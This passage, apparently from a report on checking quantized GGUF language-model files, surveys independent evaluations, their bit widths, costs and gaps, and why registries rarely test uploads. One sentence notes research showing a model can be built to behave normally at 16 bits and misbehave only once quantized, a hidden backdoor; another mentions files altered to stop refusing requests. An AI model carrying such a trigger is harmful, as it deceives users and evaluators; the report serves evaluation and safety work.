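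An exact match does not show that a file is good, since the failed Ollama files that Patodiya rebuilt matched exactly and still did not work. Liu and Tsai cite Patodiya's study as finding "silently defective official builds", but Patodiya has since withdrawn that conclusion. A match also does not show that a file is safe, because researchers have shown that someone can prepare a model that behaves normally at 16 bits and misbehaves only once quantized.

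### The independent tests so far

The table lists the main evaluations of GGUF files and shows which of the four bit widths each covers. "Distance" includes divergence, perplexity and similar measures. "Uploads" are files that the testers downloaded from other people.

| Evaluation | Outcome | Bit widths | Files tested | Published data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| localbench | Distance | 2, 4, 6, 8 | Uploads | Some scores; test text private |
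| huy-rocks.vercel.app | Distance | 2, 4, 6, 8 | Uploads | Scores; public test text |
| Lin and Sun | Distance | 2, 4, 6, 8 | Uploads | Scores |
| Marie | Tasks | 2, 4 | Uploads | Charts and some scores |
| Migdał | Tasks | 2, 4 | Uploads | Scores |
| Singh and colleagues | Tasks | 2, 4 | Uploads | Scores |
| Patodiya | Tasks | 2, 4, 6, 8 | Uploads | Answers, scores and scripts |
| Schwartz | Tasks | 8 | Uploads | Early scores |
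| ByteShape's researchers | Distance, tasks | 2, 4, 6, 8 | Uploads and 18 of their own files | Scores for every file |
| llama.cpp | Distance | 2, 4, 6, 8 | Own conversions | Scores; public test text |
| Kurt | Distance, tasks | 4, 6, 8 | Own conversions | Scores and files |
| Kadadekar | Safety | 2, 4, 6, 8 | Files run in Ollama | Scores |
| Kaya | Safety | 4 | Own conversions | Scores |

The evaluations in the first eight rows appear to be independent, since the testers didn't make the files and don't seem to gain from the ranking. They measure distance at all four widths, but they test performance on tasks mostly at 2 and 4 bits. Marie also tested a few 6-bit files, but those were models altered to stop refusing requests. The only independent task results for ordinary 6-bit uploads therefore come from Patodiya's short Python problems, which detect only severe damage. The evidence at 8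 bits isn't much broader, because Schwartz's results are early and the time limit makes them harder to interpret.

There is even less evidence on safety. Kaya made the test files without an importance matrix, and Kadadekar ran models in Ollama, whose library includes many uncalibrated files. Neither study shows how often the calibrated files that Unsloth and bartowski publish refuse harmful requests.

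Patodiya cites a smaller test by Husom and colleagues, which ran 28 Ollama files, down to 3 bits, on a Raspberry Pi and measured accuracy, speed and energy use. Another small test, a web page called *Quantization Drift*, sets text from bartowski's, Unsloth's and lmstudio-community's files of Qwen3.5-9B next to text from the 16-bit model and marks where they first differ. A difference in wording doesn't necessarily mean the quantized model's text is worse.

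Patodiya released the models' answers, so other researchers can rescore them without running the models. localbench's test text is private, so nobody else can repeat its measurements exactly.

There has been little checking relative to the number of files. localbench compared 87 files of one Qwen model, from only seven uploaders. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Unsloth's 29 compared files and 121 experimental configurations add up to 150 versions, although few people would use the experimental ones. A full count for a popular model could well reach the hundreds, and most of those files have probably never been independently tested on tasks.

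### Why outsiders test so few files

Benchmarks run slowly in llama.cpp. At The Kaitchup's pace of 10 to 20 hours per file, 87 files would take 36 to 73 days on one machine and cost about $2,250 to $4,500. That pace is for models with hundreds of billions of weights, so smaller models would be faster.

Marie tried converting GGUF files back to 16 bits so that he could run them in vLLM, which is faster. The conversion is error-prone because the tester has to reconstruct the original set of model files. Even when it works, vLLM calculates slightly differently from an engine that runs the GGUF file directly, so the result may not match what users see.

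Memory is another obstacle. For his later tests, Marie rented a machine with about 460 GB of combined memory at $1.49 an hour, which he needed to test the GGUF files of Qwen3.5 397B. The original model, at about 800 GB, was too large even for that machine.

It can also be unclear which version should count as the original. Schwartz found a notable gap between the developer's release of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Unsloth's 16-bit GGUF copy, even though the two should contain nearly the same numbers. He suspected that the conversion had lost precision in a few 32-bit tensors, but the copy still had them. Differences in software and the time limit may explain the gap. Until someone finds the cause, the measured effect of quantization depends on which version a tester compares against.

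Models and their files also change faster than testers can check them. Unsloth replaced its first Qwen3.5 files within days, and by 20 May bartowski (2026) was uploading files for the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. If a test takes two months, its results may apply to a file that Unsloth has replaced and a model that many people have stopped using.

According to The Kaitchup, uploaders race to publish the first GGUF files of a new model because the first ones get many downloads, and the makers of software for running models locally then promote them. An uploader who spends two weeks on benchmarks risks losing those users to someone who publishes without testing.

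Registries are in a better position to test, since every file passes through them and a basic check takes little computing time. Patodiya's screen could cover all the files in the Ollama study in roughly three hours on one graphics card. Yet none of the registries Patodiya examined documented such a test. Ollama's library pages also didn't state the quantization recipe or warn users about the files that had failed.

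Patodiya's account runs to October 2026 and mentions no testing scheme that a registry introduced that year, though it doesn't cover every registry. Its closest example is the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which checks how other companies run one family of models on their servers. Someone would have to maintain a similar check for downloadable files and repeat it whenever an uploader replaced a file.
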